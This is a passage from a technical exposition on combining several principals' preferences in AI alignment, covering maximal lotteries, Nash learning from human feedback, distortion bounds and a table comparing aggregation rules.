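Σ p(x)·q(y)·M(x, y) ≥ 0

for every other lottery q, so no alternative beats it on average. For two principals with equal votes, this rule is also of little use. Whenever they disagree about a pair, M is zero, so any lottery over responses that aren't worse for both of them is maximal.

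With three principals, the rules can give different results. Suppose the clinic and an insurer rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, while the association ranks them B, C, A.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda points | 4 | 4 | 1 | Tie between A and B |
| Sum of quantiles, reference gives C half the time | 1.88 | **2.13** | 1.00 | B |
| Sum of quantiles, reference gives B half the time | **1.88** | 1.75 | 0.63 | A |
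| Maximal lottery | **100%** | 0% | 0% | A |

In both quantile rows, the other two responses each have a probability of 25%. A response that the reference policy gives often widens the gap between the scores of the responses ranked above and below it. When C is common, A loses many points with the association because the association ranks A below C. The maximal lottery picks A because A wins two votes to one against each alternative.

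If the insurer instead ranks the responses C, A, B, the majorities form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The maximal lottery then chooses each response with probability one third. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses this cycle to show a weakness of a single reward model. If labellers compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted reward ranks A first, but omitting a different pair can put another response first.

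### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a policy towards a maximal lottery, usually with a drift penalty. It looks for the equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which each is rewarded when people prefer its response to the other's. This equilibrium is different from the Nash bargaining solution, though John Nash introduced both concepts.

Developers can also approximate the lottery without training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026), the system draws N responses from the reference policy, estimates which response would win each pairwise comparison, and solves the resulting game by linear programming. It then samples one response from the equilibrium distribution. With ten responses, this takes 45 comparisons.

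NLHF is ordinal when each principal's ordering counts as one vote, as in the margins above. If the developer instead uses the frequencies of noisy choices, strong preferences count for more because they produce more lopsided frequencies. Zhong and colleagues note that for two parties with Bradley–Terry preferences, the equilibrium is the policy with the highest sum of rewards. This is because the logistic function treats positive and negative differences symmetrically, so x beats y on average exactly when one party's gain from x exceeds the other's loss. For the ibuprofen question, NLHF would therefore pick the full answer and, like the sum, switch to the summary if the association's labellers became twice as noisy. NLHF can thus depend on the labellers' noise as its unit even though it never fits a reward model.

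NLHF also doesn't protect minorities. According to Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, its policy wins at least half the time against any other policy but may collapse onto the majority's favourite. This happens when the association gets its last choice, A. Showing users several samples from a collapsed policy doesn't help, because the samples are nearly identical. Cai and Zheng design a game with more players whose equilibrium keeps the responses varied. If each user can choose among k samples, their policy wins at least k/(k + 1) of the time against any policy that gives one response. This is useful only when different users can take different responses, so it doesn't help principals who must share one.

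### What orderings cost in average utility

Ignoring the strength of preferences can lead to a poor choice. In the example with three principals, suppose the clinic and the insurer value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the association values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. The maximal lottery picks A, for a total of 2, but B would have given 2.8, which is 1.4 times as much. In social choice theory, a rule's distortion is the largest possible ratio of the best available total to the total the rule achieves.

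If voters report exact orderings, the distortion can be very large. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, recall that for m options it grows at least as fast as the square root of m, even for rules that randomise and even when everyone's utilities share a standard scale. For Borda it has no limit. They then show that noisy choices improve matters. In their model, every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user picks x over y with probability σ(β·(u(x) − u(y))), where a higher β means less noise. As the number of comparisons grows, the distortion of NLHF approaches

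(β/2)·(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

and no method that sees one comparison per user can guarantee less. Standard training on one pooled reward model amounts to Borda when there is no limit on drift, and they bound its distortion by the square of this number.

| β | How often a user picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
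| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

NLHF is guaranteed to achieve at least 92% of the best average utility when users' choices are very noisy, but only 20% when they are nearly consistent.

The proof for NLHF is short. The curve σ lies below a line of slope β/4 for positive differences in utility, and above a shallower line of slope σ(β) − 1/2. Together these give

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ (β/4)·u − (σ(β) − 1/2)·v

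for any utilities u and v between 0 and 1. Now let u be a user's utility from NLHF's response and v the utility from the best policy's response. NLHF wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero on average. The average of v can therefore exceed the average of u by a factor of at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2), which equals the formula above.

To show that no method does better, Gölz and colleagues construct a population whose choices hide the best response. For example, with β = 5, 20% of users might value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 80% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority nearly always picks A and the majority still picks it 38% of the time, so A wins about half its comparisons overall. Comparisons between the other responses also split evenly. Nobody can tell from this data which response is A, even though its average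 utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

Standard training does much worse when the policy's drift is limited, and its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. This is because the pooled reward model may rank two responses wrongly if labellers mostly compared each of them with a third response, which the limit lets the policy give only rarely. The bound on NLHF's distortion is the same with or without the limit.

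These bounds may not carry over when the principals are known, because the loss arises from mixing comparisons from many anonymous users. Gölz and colleagues note that with many comparisons from one set of utilities, the Bradley–Terry model would recover the utilities up to a constant, and the distortion would be 1. A developer with plenty of separate data from the clinic and the association is in this position, if the model is right.

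Distortion is also defined in terms of average utility, which requires a common unit across principals, and ordinal rules are meant to avoid needing one. Gölz and colleagues get this unit by assuming that everyone has the same β, which is false if the association's labellers are noisier for reasons unrelated to how much they care. Distortion also depends on the zero point, since adding the same positive constant to all utilities brings the ratio closer to 1. So to calculate how much utility is lost by using only ordinal information, a developer has to accept a comparison between principals, and with that comparison they could maximise the sum directly.

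When principals don't have to share a policy, they can avoid part of the loss. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a policy that can respond differently to different groups of users, including overlapping ones. They prove that it achieves the same optimal distortion for every group at once, and that the distortion approaches 1 for a group whose members share a favourite response that the policy can always give. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under NLHF. They used the ratings as utilities, so this result also assumes that one person's rating means the same as another's.

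### The rules compared

The second column of the table lists the changes to one principal's response scores that leave each rule's choice unchanged, ignoring any drift penalty.

| Rule | Unaffected by | What puts the principals on one scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, Σ wᵢ·Jᵢ | A constant for each prompt | The unit of each reward model, usually labelling noise, and the chosen weights | Very unequal results in the warehouse test, where units were random |
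| Sum of log probabilities of beating a reference response | A constant for each prompt | Labelling noise and the reference response | Better trade-off between win rate and drift in a small language model |
| Product of expected rewards plus a fixed constant | Neither constants nor changes of unit | The constant and the reward models' units | Simulation with 24 parties, which did not vary the constant |
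| Nash solution, product of gains | Any affine transformation | The disagreement point | Theory |
| Nash solution for each training step | Any affine transformation, if the solver is exact | Distance in parameter space and the current model | Mixed results on robots, images and molecules |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, largest minimum share of best gain | Any affine transformation | The disagreement point and each principal's best gain | Loan scenario with hand-written rewards |
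| DecompR, Σ wᵢ·ûᵢ with weights based on difficulty | A constant | The judge's 1-to-10 scale and a count of each person's demands | Best of four rewards in travel planning; no test against equal weights |
| Max-quantile, largest minimum share of policies beaten | Any affine transformation | The volume of policy space | Most equal results in the warehouse test; no test against rescaled sums |
| Sum of quantile rewards, or Borda | Any monotone transformation, separately for each prompt | The reference policy or the list of responses | No direct test with several principals |
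| Maximal lottery from orderings | Any monotone transformation, separately for each prompt | One vote per principal | Theory; no use for two opposed principals |
| Maximal lottery from noisy choices, as in NLHF | A constant for each prompt | Labelling noise | Best possible distortion if everyone is equally noisy |
| DiBS over fixed responses | Any smooth monotone transformation with positive slope | Distance between options | Simulated formations and portfolios |
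| DiBS over policies | Affine transformations only, without a drift penalty and if favourite policies exist | Distance between policies | No test with learned rewards for several principals |
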